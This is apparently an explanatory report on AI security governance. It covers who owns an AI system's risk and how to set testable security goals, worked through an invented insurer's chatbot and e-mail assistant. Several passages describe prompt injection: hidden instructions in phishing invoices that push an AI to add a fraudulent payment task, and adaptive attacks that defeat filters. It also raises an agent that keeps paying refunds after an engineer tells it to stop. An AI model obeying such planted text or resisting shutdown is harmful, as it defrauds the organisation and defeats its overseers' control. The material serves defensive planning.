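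In this model, every AI system has an "AI System Owner" who oversees decisions about its development, deployment, operation and retirement. The owner must understand the system well enough to weigh its risks against its rewards, and needs the authority and resources to keep it within the organisation's values and risk tolerance. At the insurer, the data scientist who adapted the model understands it but can't postpone a launch. The managing director has that authority but may not know about the proposed refund tool. The director of customer service could be the owner after a few briefings on prompt injection, as long as the company also funds testing.

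The System Owner has to arrange an assessment of possible harms when development starts, and another if the design changes fundamentally. The owner also ensures that the legal department documents a compliance assessment before the organisation approves the system or deploys a materially new version. If the insurer let its chatbot pay refunds, the director would probably have to arrange both assessments again.

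Mäntymäki and colleagues describe two related roles. A Head of AI oversees AI across the whole organisation and makes sure it has approval and sign-off procedures. Where possible, each algorithm also has an Algorithm Owner who is responsible for it, even if it comes from a vendor. The insurer might give these roles to its chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's technology, and its lead data scientist.

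A company that borrows this definition for security has to add to it. The model mainly covers ethics and the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time, and security is not one of its eight components for governing an AI system. It is also unclear whether "overseeing" a deployment decision includes making it, so the company should state that the owner can accept or refuse the risk.

The System Owner both oversees development and judges whether the result is safe enough. NIST's framework for federal agencies gives these jobs to different people. A director who has promised the board a refund feature by March would be a poor judge of whether it is ready, so the company needs someone else to check the evidence.

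### The candidates

The CISO knows how attackers work and often leads the response to incidents. Many CISOs also have the rank for the job. Hildreth (2026) reports in *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* that executive-level titles are now the most common among security leaders. But the CISO doesn't run the service that the chatbot supports. The board will blame the CISO for a leak and is unlikely to thank them for shorter phone queues, so the CISO has a reason to refuse too many launches. A CISO who designed the controls would also be judging their own work when accepting the remaining risk.

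The CIO can cancel the chatbot's login, negotiate with cloud suppliers and pay engineers from an existing budget. This makes the CIO a natural owner for a system that every department uses, such as an internal writing assistant. But the chatbot's security depends more on other departments, such as the marketing team that writes the help pages. CIOs also have to deliver projects on time, so they may be tempted to approve a release too early.

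A chief AI officer sees all the company's AI systems and may notice when two departments are about to make the same mistake. But companies often create this role to get more use out of AI, and an executive with that task may play down the risks. A company with only two or three AI systems is also unlikely to have a chief AI officer.

The system's business owner, here the director of customer service, benefits from the chatbot and can change the service around it, for instance by having a person handle large refunds. The director may accept too much risk if a leak costs their department nothing, and also knows little about attacks on AI. But it is easier to give the director a security adviser than to give the CISO authority over customer service.

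A head of AI security specialises in protecting AI systems. In *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026), Steve Martano, a partner at the executive recruiter Artico Search, says companies will pay a premium for leaders who can connect technical security, risk and compliance and who also understand how the business wants to use AI. A specialist like this would be well suited to testing the chatbot and explaining the results, but may be too junior to cancel another department's launch.

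A committee can combine knowledge that no single executive has. It is well suited to setting rules for every AI system, such as which kinds of data may never reach an outside supplier. But staff can't reach a committee for an urgent decision at night, and each member may assume that someone else has read the test report. If the chair decides after hearing the other members, the chair is the owner and the committee only advises.

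For a system that serves one department, the business owner is usually the best choice, provided the department pays part of the cost of an incident and the CISO can raise concerns with someone more senior. The CIO is a better choice for shared technology, and the CISO for AI tools that the security team uses. In a firm of twenty people, the managing director can own the security of all its AI systems.

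### One owner for the company or one for each system

In an interview for *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026), Ryan Whelan, who leads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, argues that every organisation needs one executive who makes sure the use of AI doesn't outpace security and safety. In Whelan's experience, discussions about security usually trail behind those about using AI to speed up the business. The executive could be the CISO, but it matters more that the role is formally assigned and has the board's support.

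Two other Accenture experts put it differently and argue for shared executive accountability, as Kervin (2026) reports in *Getting more out of AI means rethinking how security works*. The two positions are compatible if executives share accountability for the company's AI as a whole and each decision still has one owner. They conflict if several executives have to answer for the same release.

A company can divide the work in three main ways:

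| Model | Who accepts a system's risks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One executive, for every AI system | Consistent decisions and a view of the total risk | Slow, and far from the daily work |
| Distributed | The business owner of each system | Decisions by people who know the service | Uneven standards, and nobody adds up the risks |
| Mixed | Business owners within set limits, and a central executive above them | Quick decisions on small risks | Disputes over which side of the limit a risk falls on |

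The central model suits a company with few systems. With 40 systems that each change three times a month, the executive would have to consider 120 changes. At half an hour each, that is 60 hours a month, so the executive would either delay changes or approve them without much thought.

The distributed model avoids this queue but can let the total risk grow unnoticed. Suppose each of 40 business owners accepts a 2% yearly chance of a serious leak, which may be reasonable for each system. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55% a year. The board might never have agreed to this total risk, even though no owner broke a rule.

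The mixed model deals with both problems fairly well. The insurer could let the director of customer service accept any risk with a plausible loss below £50,000 and send larger ones to the managing director. The central executive would keep a running total of the accepted risks and lower the limit if the total grew too high. The limit needs to cover data as well as money, because people tend to underestimate a loss when a higher estimate would require someone else's approval. Any risk to medical details could go to the managing director automatically. The Hourglass Model is also mixed, since it has a Head of AI for the organisation and an owner for each system.

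### Releasing an agent with a RACI chart

Suppose the insurer wants its chatbot to pay refunds of up to £50 without a person approving each one. This makes the chatbot an agent that can spend the company's money. A RACI chart for the release could look like this:

| Person or group | Part in the decision | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Director of customer service | Accountable | Decides whether to release the agent, and accepts the residual risk |
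| Head of AI security | Responsible | Tests the agent and describes the remaining risks |
| CIO | Responsible | Has engineers set up the agent's account, its spending cap and the off switch |
| CISO | Consulted | Advises on likely attacks and on whether the tests were good enough |
| Chief AI officer | Consulted | Compares the plan with the company's other agents |
| Legal department | Consulted | Documents whether the agent complies with the law |
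| AI committee | Informed | Learns of the decision and checks whether its general rules need changing |
| Telephone staff | Informed | Learn when refunds start and how to report a suspicious one |

A real insurer might not have all these posts, and one person could hold several of them. The chart also covers only the agent's release. The CIO may be accountable for the login service, for example, without having the authority to launch the agent.

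The decision starts with evidence from the people responsible. Suppose the head of AI security finds that 3 of 1,000 test attacks obtained a refund the customer wasn't owed. A fraudster with a script could send 10,000 similar messages in a day and expect about 30 refunds, worth £1,500. The CIO's engineers can cap total refunds at £2,000 a day, so even a much better attack couldn't cost more than that before someone noticed. The director then decides whether quicker refunds are worth this risk. The CISO may recommend waiting, and the director has to listen but may disagree.

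If the director and the CIO were both accountable, the company would need a rule for when they disagree. If either could approve the release, the more lenient of the two would always decide. If both had to approve it, either could block it, and after a fraud each could say they had relied on the other's signature.

Sharing accountability can also make people less careful. Suppose an owner who knows nobody else will check has an 80% chance of noticing a serious flaw in the plan. Two owners who each relax might have a 50% chance each, so at least one would notice the flaw 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time. If both stayed as careful as the single owner, that would rise to 96%. These figures are invented, and people don't always relax when they share a task, but the risk that they will is a reason to have several people check separate parts of the work for flaws while one person makes the decision.

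The accountable person needs a deputy for holidays and nights. The deputy takes over the whole decision for a stated period, so only one person is accountable at any time.

### How companies assign the job now

The best recent figures come from a 2026 study by Artico Search and IANS, a security research and advisory firm. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 514 CISOs answered the study's questions about AI. Those questions were new in 2026, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

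| Company's yearly revenue | CISOs who answered | Most common owner of AI governance | Share owned by the CISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | CISO (26%), then CIO (20%) | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | CIO (38%) | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%), then CIO (18%) | 7% |

Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Coker gives the range as 14% to 19%. The share was no lower at large companies than at small ones, even though large companies can afford more specialised executives.

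The fall in the CISO's share is probably too large to be due to chance, if the CISOs surveyed were typical of their companies. The chief AI officer's lead at the largest companies is much less certain. With 73 respondents, 22% is about 16 people and 18% is about 13, so the CIO could have come first if a few people had answered differently. This study therefore doesn't show that large companies have settled on the chief AI officer.

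The study covered AI governance, which is broader than AI security. A company could give governance to its chief AI officer and leave security with the CISO, or could have no executive in charge of AI but a capable owner for each system. Companies outside the 15% to 19% may also lack owners for particular systems. The share of companies where nobody owns AI security could therefore be higher or lower than that range.

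The study also covered whether companies had a head of AI security. At companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, 65% had assigned the role, but only 18% had made it a dedicated post. The other 47% combined it with another leadership job. At companies with revenue below $1 billion, 44% had assigned the role, 6% as a dedicated post and 38% as a combined one.

Coker compares the 65% with 9% of medium-sized companies and 6% of small ones, which probably exaggerates the gap. The 6% matches Hinton's figure for dedicated posts alone, and the 9% probably also leaves out combined roles. Large companies do have more heads of AI security, but most of these people also have another job. Giving the CISO the extra title may change little about how the company works.

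Board committees on AI ethics or responsible AI are rarer. Hinton reports that 21% of the largest companies had fully set one up, compared with 9% of smaller ones, and that between 43% and 48% had no plans for one. Not having one needn't be a weakness, because a board can discuss AI risks in its existing risk committee.

Only CISOs answered these questions, and they may not know about every arrangement outside security. IANS sells security research and Artico recruits for such posts, so both benefit if companies believe they need new roles. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's description of the head of AI security as one of the fastest-emerging roles, though it doesn't mean the figures are wrong.

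### Accountability without authority

Many security leaders object that naming an owner may only create someone to blame. Experts in TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) say that CISOs could take the blame for AI incidents they can't prevent, and that their authority therefore has to match their accountability.

Erwin (2026), CISO at the cloud company Fastly, explains in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* that the mismatch can arise when one team has the vulnerability, another runs the affected servers and a third has to respond, while the board holds one executive accountable for the outcome. In a Fastly survey, 73% of organisations said the CISO is ultimately accountable for a breach, but only 43% said ownership was clear.

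Erwin still wants CISOs to be accountable for the risks within their remit, and wants the teams that control budgets and systems to take responsibility too. The dispute is therefore about what an organisation should give the person it names as owner. An owner who can't delay a release by a week, or spend a few thousand pounds on a test, without asking permission probably has too little authority. If the insurer can't give the director of customer service these powers, it should name someone more senior.

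Even an owner with formal powers may hesitate to use them. Whelan admits that the responsible executive could feel they are "fighting an uphill battle", because the job is to ask colleagues to slow down. Whelan suggests involving leaders who already deal with risk, such as the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) and the chief risk officer. Three more specific measures can protect the owner and improve the decision.

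The right to stop a release is the most important. The accountable owner needs it by definition, but the company can also let the CISO order a temporary pause. This doesn't create a second owner, because the CISO can delay the refund agent but can't release it. To prevent a permanent veto, the insurer could let the pause lapse after five working days unless the managing director extends it. As with the off switch, the company shouldn't punish false alarms.

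Written risk acceptance shows who made a decision and what they knew. Suppose the CISO asks for £15,000 to add an extra identity check before each refund, and the director refuses because many customers would give up before completing it. The record should describe the risk, the likely loss, the rejected measure and the director's reason, and include the director's signature and an expiry date. If fraudsters later exploit the missing check, the company can see that the CISO proposed it. Erwin says boards should ask whether the organisation gave the CISO the means to deal with a risk and, if the organisation delayed action, who accepted the risk. Without a record, the company may not be able to answer the second question.

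People can also use signatures to avoid responsibility. A security team could send the director a form listing 80 risks and treat the signature as proof that every problem now belongs to customer service. Erwin reports that 94% of organisations are changing their policies on CISO liability, and warns that legal support and disclosure procedures don't repair systems. A short form that gives the three worst outcomes in pounds or in numbers of customers is harder to sign without reading. The expiry date matters because a risk that was tolerable for a one-month trial may not be for two years.

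If the owner and the CISO can't agree, either should be able to take the matter to the managing director, who has to decide by a fixed date. If the managing director misses the date, the agent stays switched off. A managing director who orders the release against the owner's advice takes over accountability from the owner, and the insurer should record this. Otherwise it could overrule the owner and later blame them for the result.

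These measures depend on senior managers respecting them when a profitable launch is at stake. A board that routinely overrules the owner will have little protection, even with good paperwork. The paperwork will still show who overruled whom, which may make the board more careful.

### What a customer still owns when it uses someone else's model

An owner inside the company has no direct authority over its suppliers. How much this matters depends on who runs and trains the model. OWASP describes three cases, in which the customer's duties grow as it takes over more of the work:

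| Case | What an outside party does | What the customer owns |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Runs the model and the servers it needs | The application, prompts, retrieved data, accounts, tool permissions, handling of outputs and monitoring |
| External model run in-house | Creates the model and may issue new versions | All of the above, plus the choice of model, checks that its files are genuine, secure installation, isolation, updates and capacity |
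| Model that the customer trains or adapts | May provide data, a base model or computing power | All of the above, plus the training data, the training process, the evaluation, the finished model and the decision to release it |

The supplier of a hosted model deals with attacks on the computers that run it. But if a customer persuades an insurer's chatbot to give an unjustified refund, the weakness is probably in the insurer's refund tool, which the supplier may not know about, or in the permissions of the chatbot's account.

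The insurer's data also goes to the supplier. The model must process a customer's message to answer it, so the supplier's computers hold the message in readable form, at least briefly. OWASP advises customers to find out where the model runs, what the supplier logs, how long it keeps the logs and whether it trains on the data. The answers can depend on the licence. Some vendors use "private instance" to mean only a private connection to a model that runs on their shared computers.

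Running an external model in-house keeps the messages on computers that the insurer controls, but the insurer takes on work that the supplier used to do, such as protecting the model's files and installing updates. The insurer also still depends on whoever made the model. If an attacker planted a hidden behaviour during training, the insurer would install it with the model. Checking that the downloaded files are genuine would not help, because the flaw would be in the genuine files.

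A company that trains its own model has to protect the training data and decide when the model is good enough to use. It may still buy data or rent computers from suppliers, but it can't assume that anyone else has checked the training data for false records.

The insurer's chatbot doesn't fit any row neatly, because the insurer adapted a model that the supplier hosts. OWASP places this between the hosted and self-trained cases, with shared responsibilities. The insurer chose the old support chats and should have removed personal details from them. The supplier may store both the chats and the adapted model. If a customer asks the insurer to erase their data, it isn't obvious who has to delete the copy on the supplier's computers, or what should happen to a model already trained on it. The insurer and supplier should settle both questions in their contract before anyone uploads the chats.

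Choosing between the three cases is a security decision that belongs to the accountable owner. When a company can't accept the risk of sending out certain data, OWASP considers self-hosting a smaller model the safest option, though the smaller model will typically perform worse. It also points out that a vendor may protect its computers better than the customer could. For example, an insurer with two security engineers might move its model in-house to protect medical details, then expose them through a server nobody had updated.

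### Provider and customer in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix divides the work further. Its 18 domains range from auditing to managing employees' devices, and the guidance distinguishes customers from the companies that provide cloud services, models, applications and orchestration (the software that connects models to other components).

Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines a model provider as an organisation that develops, trains and distributes models for others to build on. The companion document, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), defines a customer as an organisation that uses AI services, platforms or applications and is responsible for controls on the resulting risks within its own organisation. The same control can require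 quite different work from each:

| Control | Model provider | AI customer |
|---|---|---|
| Audit policy | Covers the choice of training data, the model's design, training, validation and testing | Covers the use of AI services and whether providers' assurances meet the customer's needs |
| Independent assessment | Hires qualified outsiders at least once a year | Reads the results and asks about gaps that affect its own use |
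| Risk-based assessment | Concentrates on training data, bias and how well the model withstands attack | Checks the provider's statements and compares the system with its own risk tolerance |
| Repairs after an audit | Plans the repairs, carries them out and checks them | Tracks serious findings and checks that the repairs work for its own system |

Model providers can't do the customer's part of the security work because they don't know how much risk the customer will accept. Suppose an assessor finds that a model occasionally repeats text from earlier in a conversation. A company that uses the model to write advertisements could ignore this, but an insurer using it would need to know whether the text could come from another customer's conversation.

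The insurer could have more than one role. It uses a supplier's model, which makes it a customer. It has also built an application for the public, so some of the guidance for application providers may apply. It isn't a model provider by this definition because it doesn't distribute its adapted model to others, but it should still use the provider's checks on training data.

One of the matrix's controls requires organisations to set out which party owns each of the others. For customers, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests separate owners for supplier risk, legal compliance, and the fit between the AI system and the business's processes and risk tolerance. This division is useful, but as with many RACI charts, all three owners could do their jobs properly and still disagree about whether to keep the supplier. The insurer should have them report to the director of customer service on questions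 about the chatbot.

The guidance also covers the contract, which can make a customer's expectations binding. The service agreement should include security requirements, notice of changes, logging, communication during incidents, a right to audit and terms for ending the service. The insurer needs notice of changes so that it can retest the chatbot when the supplier replaces the model. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends reviewing agreements at least once a year. It also suggests that customers rehearse their response to a supplier reporting a security incident. By rehearsing, the insurer might discover that nobody would see a warning sent at the weekend, because the supplier's warnings go to a purchasing manager who works only on weekdays.

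### When a supplier will not show its controls

A mid-sized insurer can't make a large AI company accept every contract clause it wants. Large suppliers often offer standard terms, and OWASP notes that model providers are typically not very open about their security measures. The customer can first ask for existing evidence, such as an independent auditor's report or published test results. It can also run test attacks on the model, within the supplier's terms, to see how it behaves. These tests don't show who can read the supplier's logs.

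If the supplier still won't provide enough evidence, the insurer can, as before, accept the risk, add protections or change supplier, but these options don't suit every risk equally well. If the insurer can't find out how the supplier guards its logs, it can have its own engineers remove names and policy numbers from messages before sending them. If it can't find out how well the model resists manipulation, it can limit what the refund tool will pay. But it can do little to protect itself against the supplier suddenly withdrawing the service, apart from arranging a second supplier or keeping enough telephone staff.

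Accepting the risk may be reasonable when little is at stake. The director should then sign a statement of the specific unknown, such as "we don't know how long the supplier keeps conversations", and reconsider the decision when the contract is up for renewal. A general statement that the supplier has a good reputation would give the next director nothing to check.

The insurer can reject the supplier most easily before it has signed a contract and built its software around the supplier's model. So the purchasing department should not be able to sign until the accountable owner has seen the supplier's answers and which questions the supplier declined to answer.

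## What should the goals say, and how do they decide which controls to choose?

An accountable owner can refuse to release an AI system, but needs goals to judge it against. "The chatbot must be secure" is too vague, because nobody can say which controls would satisfy it. Security engineers have two established ways to turn a general worry into testable goals. They can start with the threats to the system or with the losses the organisation could not accept.

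### Starting with threats

Common Criteria (2022) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, such as operating systems and electronic passports. An evaluation starts from a description of the security problem, which consists of threats, policies and assumptions. A threat is harm to an asset by someone or something, such as a hacker, a careless user or an accident. Policies are security rules that the organisation or the law imposes. Assumptions describe the environment the product will run in.

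The writer then sets objectives, which outline a solution in plain language. Some objectives are for the product and others are for its surroundings. Only after that does the writer translate the product's objectives into detailed requirements, using a standard vocabulary so that evaluators know what to test and buyers can compare products. For the insurer's chatbot, the result could look like this:

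| Stage | For the insurer's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Threat | A customer persuades the chatbot to reveal a neighbour's claims |
| Policy | Only policyholders and people they authorise may see a claim |
| Assumption | Each website login belongs to the right customer |
| Objective for the chatbot | Show customers only their own records |
| Objective for its surroundings | Telephone staff check a caller's identity before resetting a password |
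| Requirement | The look-up function takes the customer number from the login session and accepts no other |

Each objective has to trace to some part of the problem, and each part of the problem needs at least one objective. The insurer would have to justify adding a prompt filter, as it would under ISO/IEC 42001. The tracing would also expose a known threat that nobody had dealt with.

An objective in Common Criteria is more specific than a security goal. One of the standard's examples is to identify and authenticate all users before they can use a service, which already specifies a method. The insurer therefore needs to agree on its goal for customer records before it writes the objectives. Some evaluations can skip the product's objectives and link the requirements directly to the security problem, but they still start from a description of that problem.

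This approach has two weaknesses for AI systems. One is that the standard doesn't cover how to describe the problem, even though it states that an evaluation's usefulness depends heavily on that description. The insurer's directors still have to decide which harms they are worried about.

The other weakness is that evaluators accept assumptions without testing them. Writers can't make assumptions about the product itself. But if a third-party component can't be evaluated because there is no evidence about it, it counts as part of the product's surroundings, with an objective that it works as intended. A rented language model could easily be treated this way. The insurer could then pass an evaluation based on the assumption that the model would never obey a fraudster. David C recommends starting more cautiously, by treating a successful prompt injection as though the attacker had direct access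 to every tool the model can call.

### Starting with losses

William Young and Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), which adapts a technique that engineers use to prevent accidents in aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Analysts start by listing the losses that the organisation can't accept. The operator of a nuclear plant, for example, wants to produce power without releasing radioactivity, so a release would be on its list. At this stage it doesn't matter whether a burst pipe or a saboteur would cause the release.

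The analysts then work out which conditions could lead to those losses, and draw a diagram of how the people and machines in the system control one another. They use it to look for control actions that could cause a loss. An action can be harmful in itself, missing when somebody needs it, badly timed, or too long or too short. If the insurer's chatbot could pay refunds, the analysts might find these four problems:

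- It pays a refund that the insurer doesn't owe.
- It fails to pay a refund that the insurer does owe.
- It pays before anyone has checked the customer's identity.
- It keeps paying after an engineer has told it to stop.

Each problem leads to a constraint on the system, such as "no refund before an identity check". The analysts wait until the end to consider how an attacker might break the constraints. From a list of attacks on language models, the insurer would probably have identified the unjustified refund, but not the engineer who can't stop the payments.

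Young and Leveson describe this as putting strategy before tactics. Tactics are ways to guard a network against particular threats, such as placing barriers along an attacker's likely route. Strategy is about which services the organisation has to keep running and which losses it can't accept. They recommend starting with strategy because a list of losses is short, whereas threats are numerous and keep changing. A company can also redesign its own system but has little influence over its attackers. At the insurer, blocking prompt injection is a tactic, while keeping customers from seeing one another's claims is a strategic goal that still applies if attackers switch to stolen passwords.

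In safety engineering comparisons, the technique underlying Young and Leveson's approach uncovered accident scenarios that older methods had missed. When they proposed the approach for security, they had only promising case studies to support it. The safety results don't show that it finds attacks better than a threat-based analysis would. Young and Leveson also accept that nobody can prove that a list of losses is complete.

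In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted the same technique to AI agents. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and e-mails the other people involved. They list everyone the agent affects, ask what each person values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. This can happen without an attacker. If a medical appointment clashes with a meeting, the agent might move the meeting and mention the appointment in its e-mail to colleagues.

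The researchers turn the most important losses into requirements, then into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. One rule blocks any e-mail containing details private to someone other than the recipient. They checked the rules on a mathematical model of the agent. Without the rules, the checking program quickly found a sequence of steps that leaked private data, but with them it found none among the sequences it examined. The researchers had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents, and the rules depend on somebody labelling private data correctly. Still, the example shows how an organisation can turn a value such as privacy into a rule that software can enforce.

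An organisation can use both approaches. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises using both component-driven and system-driven views of risk. For AI systems, losses are probably the better starting point for a conversation with the owner, because a director can discuss them without technical knowledge. Threats are more useful afterwards, when testers need to know how someone might cause those losses.

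### What makes a goal usable

NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* states its principles as outcomes rather than as a checklist, which leaves organisations free to choose their controls. But the owner of a particular AI system needs more detail than a general principle can give. A usable goal has six parts: an asset, an adversary, a tolerated loss, a measure, an owner and a review date.

Each goal should name its asset specifically enough for an engineer to find it. "Customer data" could mean anything from a postcode to a medical report, and the insurer will probably want to protect the two differently.

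The attacker named in a goal determines which tests can show whether the system meets it. Someone who can only send e-mails to the insurer has fewer options than an employee with an administrator's password, so a system could meet its goal against the first and fail against the second. Some goals also specify how skilled the attacker is, as those set by frontier AI developers often do.

The tolerated loss needs an amount and a period. A company may need different controls to meet a limit of "£500 a month on average" than to meet one of "no more than £500 in any month".

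The measure is how the company checks whether it is meeting the goal. If the insurer counts only the frauds that customers or staff report, the figure may be low because nobody is looking for the others. Checking a random sample of refunds each month would be better.

Each goal needs an owner who can accept or refuse the remaining risk, even if a RACI chart spreads the work across several teams. It also needs a review date, because the system, the attackers and the business will change. An owner can start by asking, as Sullivan suggests, what must be true before the system is allowed to operate inside the business.

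### An invented example: the insurer's e-mail assistant

Suppose the insurer builds a second AI system, an assistant that answers customers' e-mails. All the figures in this example are invented. The assistant uses a hosted model, reads 40,000 e-mails a month, retrieves policy files and can refund up to £200 without human approval.

OWASP uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system in which an attacker can manipulate the model, and the model can reach sensitive data and send data where the attacker will see it. The assistant meets all three conditions because it reads e-mails from strangers, opens policy files and writes replies.

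The attacks are also realistic. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on research by the security company Barracuda into e-mails that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants. In one example, the attacker hid text in an invoice to make the AI summarising the e-mail add a fake priority task, changing a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would send the attacker money.

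The insurer names the director of customer service as the assistant's owner. After talking to the CISO, the director agrees on three goals:

| Part | Refund fraud | Policy files | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The insurer's money | Customers' policy files | The ability to stop the assistant |
| Adversary | Anyone who can send an e-mail | Anyone who can send an e-mail | Anyone who has found a way to manipulate the assistant |
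| Tolerated loss | £500 in any month | No disclosure of another customer's file | 15 minutes of operation after the first alert |
| Measure | Fraud found by checking a sample of refunds | Monthly attempts by testers to obtain another customer's file, plus reported leaks | Time taken in unannounced drills |
| Review | Every three months, or when the refund limit changes | Every three months, or when the assistant gets a new source of data | After each drill or incident |

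None of these goals mentions a filter, an approval step or any other control, so the director can compare controls by how much each one helps to meet the goals.

### Refund fraud

Assume that 40 of the 40,000 e-mails are malicious. The attackers ask for as much money as they can get, and every malicious e-mail that reaches the assistant succeeds. The insurer is considering a filter that stops 95% of malicious e-mails, and a rule that a person must approve any refund above £50. Assume for now that the person always spots a fraudulent request. Attackers who know the rule will then ask for £50.

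| Controls | Malicious e-mails that get through | Loss from each | Expected fraud a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | £200 | £8,000 |
| Filter | 2 | £200 | £400 |
| Human approval above £50 | 40 | £50 | £2,000 |
| Both | 2 | £50 | £100 |

The filter is the better of the two controls for this goal, but on its own it would let fraud exceed the insurer's £500 limit in about 32% of months. Two e-mails get past it in an average month, which keeps average fraud below the limit. But if each malicious e-mail independently has a 5% chance of getting through, some months will have three or more, and three refunds of £200 come to £600. With both controls, eleven e-mails would have to get through in one month to exceed the limit, which would almost never happen.

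How valuable each control looks depends on the order in which the insurer adds them. If the filter comes first, it saves £7,600 a month, and approval then saves only another £300. Suppose staff have to check 300 genuine refunds above £50 each month, at three minutes each and £25 an hour. This costs £375, so a manager who looked only at average losses would drop the approval step. The director has a reason to keep it, because the goal is for losses to stay below £500 every month.

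If approval comes first, the filter saves £1,900 a month, or £22,800 a year. At a price of £20,000 a year, it would barely pay for itself.

### Policy files

The filter helps much less with the second goal. The two e-mails that get past it each month could ask for another customer's file instead of a refund, which makes 24 attempts a year. Even if the assistant complied with only one in ten, the chance of at least one disclosure in a year would be 1 − 0.9^24, or about 92%. The approval rule doesn't help, because these e-mails don't ask for money.

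To meet this goal, the insurer has to limit access outside the model. When an e-mail arrives, ordinary software can compare the sender's address with customers' registered addresses. If one matches, the software lets the assistant open only that customer's file and sends the reply only to the registered address. Otherwise, the assistant can answer general questions but can't open any file. This follows a rule David C passes on from an online discussion, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

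Keeping the reply address fixed matters because attackers can fake the sender's address. The e-mail that Barracuda analysed looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. If a fraudster pretends to be a customer, the assistant may open that customer's file, but the reply still goes to the real customer.

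The software also has to start afresh with each e-mail, or details from one customer's file could remain in the text the model reads when it answers the next customer. The insurer also needs to protect the registered addresses, because a fraudster who persuades telephone staff to change one will receive the assistant's replies to that customer. In Common Criteria terms, protecting the addresses is an objective for the assistant's operational environment. Telephone staff may not report to the people who built the assistant, so the director has to make sure somebody is responsible for this objective.

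### Shutdown

For the third goal, the insurer needs an alert, an off switch and someone on duty who can use it, because neither the filter nor the access limits will stop the assistant in an emergency. The main cost is paying people to be on call at night and at weekends.

The insurer also needs the refund software to limit how much the assistant can pay out in an hour. The assistant normally reads about 14 e-mails in 15 minutes, but attackers can send them much faster. If they sent 1,000 malicious e-mails in that time, the filter would let about 50 through. Even if the person on duty met the 15-minute goal, those 50 would cost the insurer £2,500 under the approval rule, five times what it tolerates in a month.

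### How the ranking changes with the goal

| Control | Refund fraud | Policy files | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Most useful single control | Reduces attempts but doesn't meet the goal | No help |
| Human approval above £50 | Second most useful | No help | No help |
| File access limits outside the model | Little help | Essential | No help |
| Off switch and person on duty | Shortens an attack | Shortens an attack | Essential |

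A company that bought the filter first could easily think it had finished. Its monthly report would show that the filter had stopped 38 of 40 malicious e-mails, and expected fraud would have fallen from £8,000 to £400. The report would not show that the other two e-mails could reach any customer's file, or that nobody could switch the assistant off on a Saturday. The company might eventually discover both problems, but if it had set a goal about policy files, it would have found the first one before the assistant opened any e-mail.

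The filter is worth buying, since it reduces fraud more than any other single control here and protects the assistant against mistakes in the access limits. But the insurer should build the access limits and the off switch before launch, because it can't meet two of its three goals without them.

### Attackers who adapt

The 95% is the least reliable figure in the example. A vendor may have measured it honestly on a fixed set of known attacks, but real attackers change their messages when the old ones stop working.

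*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small language model, using both attacks fixed in advance and attacks that could adapt. The most successful attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average when fixed and 41.8% when adaptive. Some defences that had done well against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. The gap between the averages was smaller on another model, at 11.5 percentage points, so the insurer can't apply these figures directly to its own filter.

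More capable models remain vulnerable to prompt injection. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that frontier models now resist most older attacks, but their resistance falls as the attacker becomes more capable. They tested Google's models without the extra protections Google puts around them, so the results apply to the models alone.

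The effect on the insurer's refund losses would be large:

| Share of malicious e-mails the filter stops | E-mails that get through | Fraud with the filter alone | Fraud with filter and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | £400 | £100 |
| 80% | 8 | £1,600 | £400 |
| 50% | 20 | £4,000 | £1,000 |

To keep average fraud at or below £500 a month, the filter has to stop at least 93.75% of malicious e-mails on its own, but only 75% if the insurer also has the approval rule. The rule seemed to save just £300 a month, but it would save £3,000 if the filter's success rate fell to 50%, so its main value is to protect the insurer if the filter works less well than expected.

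A short test can't show whether the filter is good enough. If it stops 190 of 200 test e-mails, its true success rate on similar e-mails could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%, so it could be above or below 93.75%. The e-mails that get through are also unlikely to be independent of one another, because an attacker who finds a wording that works will send it again.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust short tests. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a chatbot protected by various defences, learning from its failures. Every defence that relied on a model eventually failed. The one that screened incoming messages was the first to fail badly, after about 390 attacks. Failures usually came suddenly, after a long period when the attacker achieved almost nothing, so a filter's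 good record last month may do little to predict how it performs next month.

In the same study, separate software used a fixed rule to check the chatbot's replies for the secrets, and it let none through in 15,000 attacks. This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers counted a leak only if a reply contained text from the chatbot's instructions, which is also what the rule blocked. A disguised secret could have passed the rule without being counted as a leak. Some of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying defences.

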